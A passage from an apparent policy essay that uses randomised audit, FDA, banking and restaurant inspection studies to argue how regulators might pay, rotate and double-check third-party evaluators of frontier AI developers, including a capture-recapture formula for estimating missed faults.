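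The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new scheme, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

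Under this scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't just due to hiring better people. The plants also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Because plants were assigned to the new scheme at random, this is the strongest evidence in this section that a reform changed what inspectors reported. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because they were all introduced together. The factory study suggests that payment matters at least somewhat. Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, twice the difference a returning auditor made.

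Under the Illinois audit law, large AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors, like the plants in Gujarat. Frontier AI auditors have reputations to protect and mostly work in the open, so they probably won't invent results as freely as those in Gujarat did. But a developer choosing among auditors may well prefer the one who raised the fewest problems elsewhere. A state could reduce this risk by collecting the fees into a fund, assigning auditors itself and paying somebody to repeat part of each audit.

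### Rotation when there are few companies

The FDA could send investigators to a different device plant every time because it had over two thousand to choose from. There are perhaps five leading AI developers. An evaluator who did four evaluations a year and could never return to the same company would run out in 15 months.

Alternating between two teams is more realistic. Each can keep what it knows about a developer while the other checks its work. Some support for this comes from the FDA's results for return visits after someone else's inspection, and from a study of American banks that Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues published in 2014. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule, and the federal examiners were almost twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. The schedule didn't depend on the bank's condition, so most of the difference must have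 come from the examiners. Alternating made it possible to measure how lenient the state examiners were by comparison.

Rotation also has drawbacks. A new evaluator has to learn a developer's systems from the beginning, and METR's investigators at OpenAI took over two weeks to realise that a word in the logs was an agent's name. Changing evaluators also makes verdicts less consistent. Macher and colleagues heard from drug companies and FDA investigators that manufacturers avoided improving their processes, partly because a different investigator might object to the change. A developer could likewise hesitate to replace a monitoring system that the last evaluator approved.

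An institute can limit both problems by having the outgoing and incoming evaluators overlap for a period and judge the same logs separately. If the newcomer is much stricter, the institute will find out before it mistakes the stricter judgments for a decline in the developer's performance.

### Mixed teams and second readers

Pairing an inspector who knows the developer with a newcomer doesn't automatically solve the problem. In the factory study, the 4% shortfall applied to any team with at least one returning member, and some of those teams must have included newcomers. A newcomer may follow a colleague who already knows where everything is.

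It would probably help if inspectors who know a system and those who don't worked separately at first. Suppose Ruth has tested a developer's models three times and Amina never has. Amina should read the logs and list the faults she finds before she sees Ruth's list or last year's report. Ruth can then explain which of Amina's findings are harmless quirks of the system, and Amina can ask why Ruth stopped worrying about the others.

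Their separate lists also give a rough estimate of what they both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If Ruth finds a faults, Amina finds b, and m of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / m.

| | Ruth finds | Amina finds | On both lists | Found in all | Estimated total | Probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists mostly agree | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
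| Lists mostly differ | 12 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

The estimate assumes that the two inspectors work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to miss subtle faults, so the true total is likely to be higher. Even so, a team with the second pair of lists should keep looking.

Comparing these private lists with the final report would show whether an inspector missed a fault or noticed it and left it out, which none of the inspection studies could measure directly. If Ruth's list includes a fault that her report omits, she noticed it and decided not to report it. She may have had a good reason, but someone who doesn't deal with the developer should ask her for it. If the fault was in the logs but never reached her list, she needs a checklist or a different company to inspect more than she needs a talk about independence.

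Second readers are also more useful in AI evaluation than in most inspections, because they can read the same transcript the evaluator read, while a restaurant inspector's colleague can't see last Tuesday's kitchen. An institute could give a tenth of each evaluator's transcripts to someone who has never met the developer's staff, without telling the evaluator which tenth. But that reader could check only what the test recorded. To find out whether the evaluator chose the wrong tasks or gave the model too few tokens, someone would have to rerun part of the test, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements.

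### How far restaurants and factories are a guide

The finding about payment probably carries over best, because wanting to keep a client doesn't depend on the technology. The finding that people overlook things in familiar places should carry over too, though nobody can say how much. A restaurant inspector has a list of 1,000 known violations, while an evaluator may be looking for behaviour that has no name yet. Last year's experience might help her recognise it, or make her look in the wrong place.

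The amount of contact also differs greatly. FDA inspections of device plants were normally two years apart, and familiarity still seemed to matter by the second visit. Apollo's team at OpenAI is due to stay for four months, or about eighty working days with the same engineers. If friendliness is the main problem, it could be much worse there than in any of these studies. But these evaluators also have far more to learn about the site than a restaurant inspector does, so ending their stay early would waste more knowledge.

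Banks resemble AI developers more closely, with their complicated systems, commercial secrets and resident teams. The evidence about resident bank examiners is weaker, though, because it comes mostly from reviews written after something went wrong. No study has followed evaluators inside AI companies for long enough to show when familiarity starts to hurt their work more than it helps. Until one does, a regulator could reasonably keep an evaluator at one developer for several months, have someone else do the next assessment, and let the first evaluator return for the one after that.
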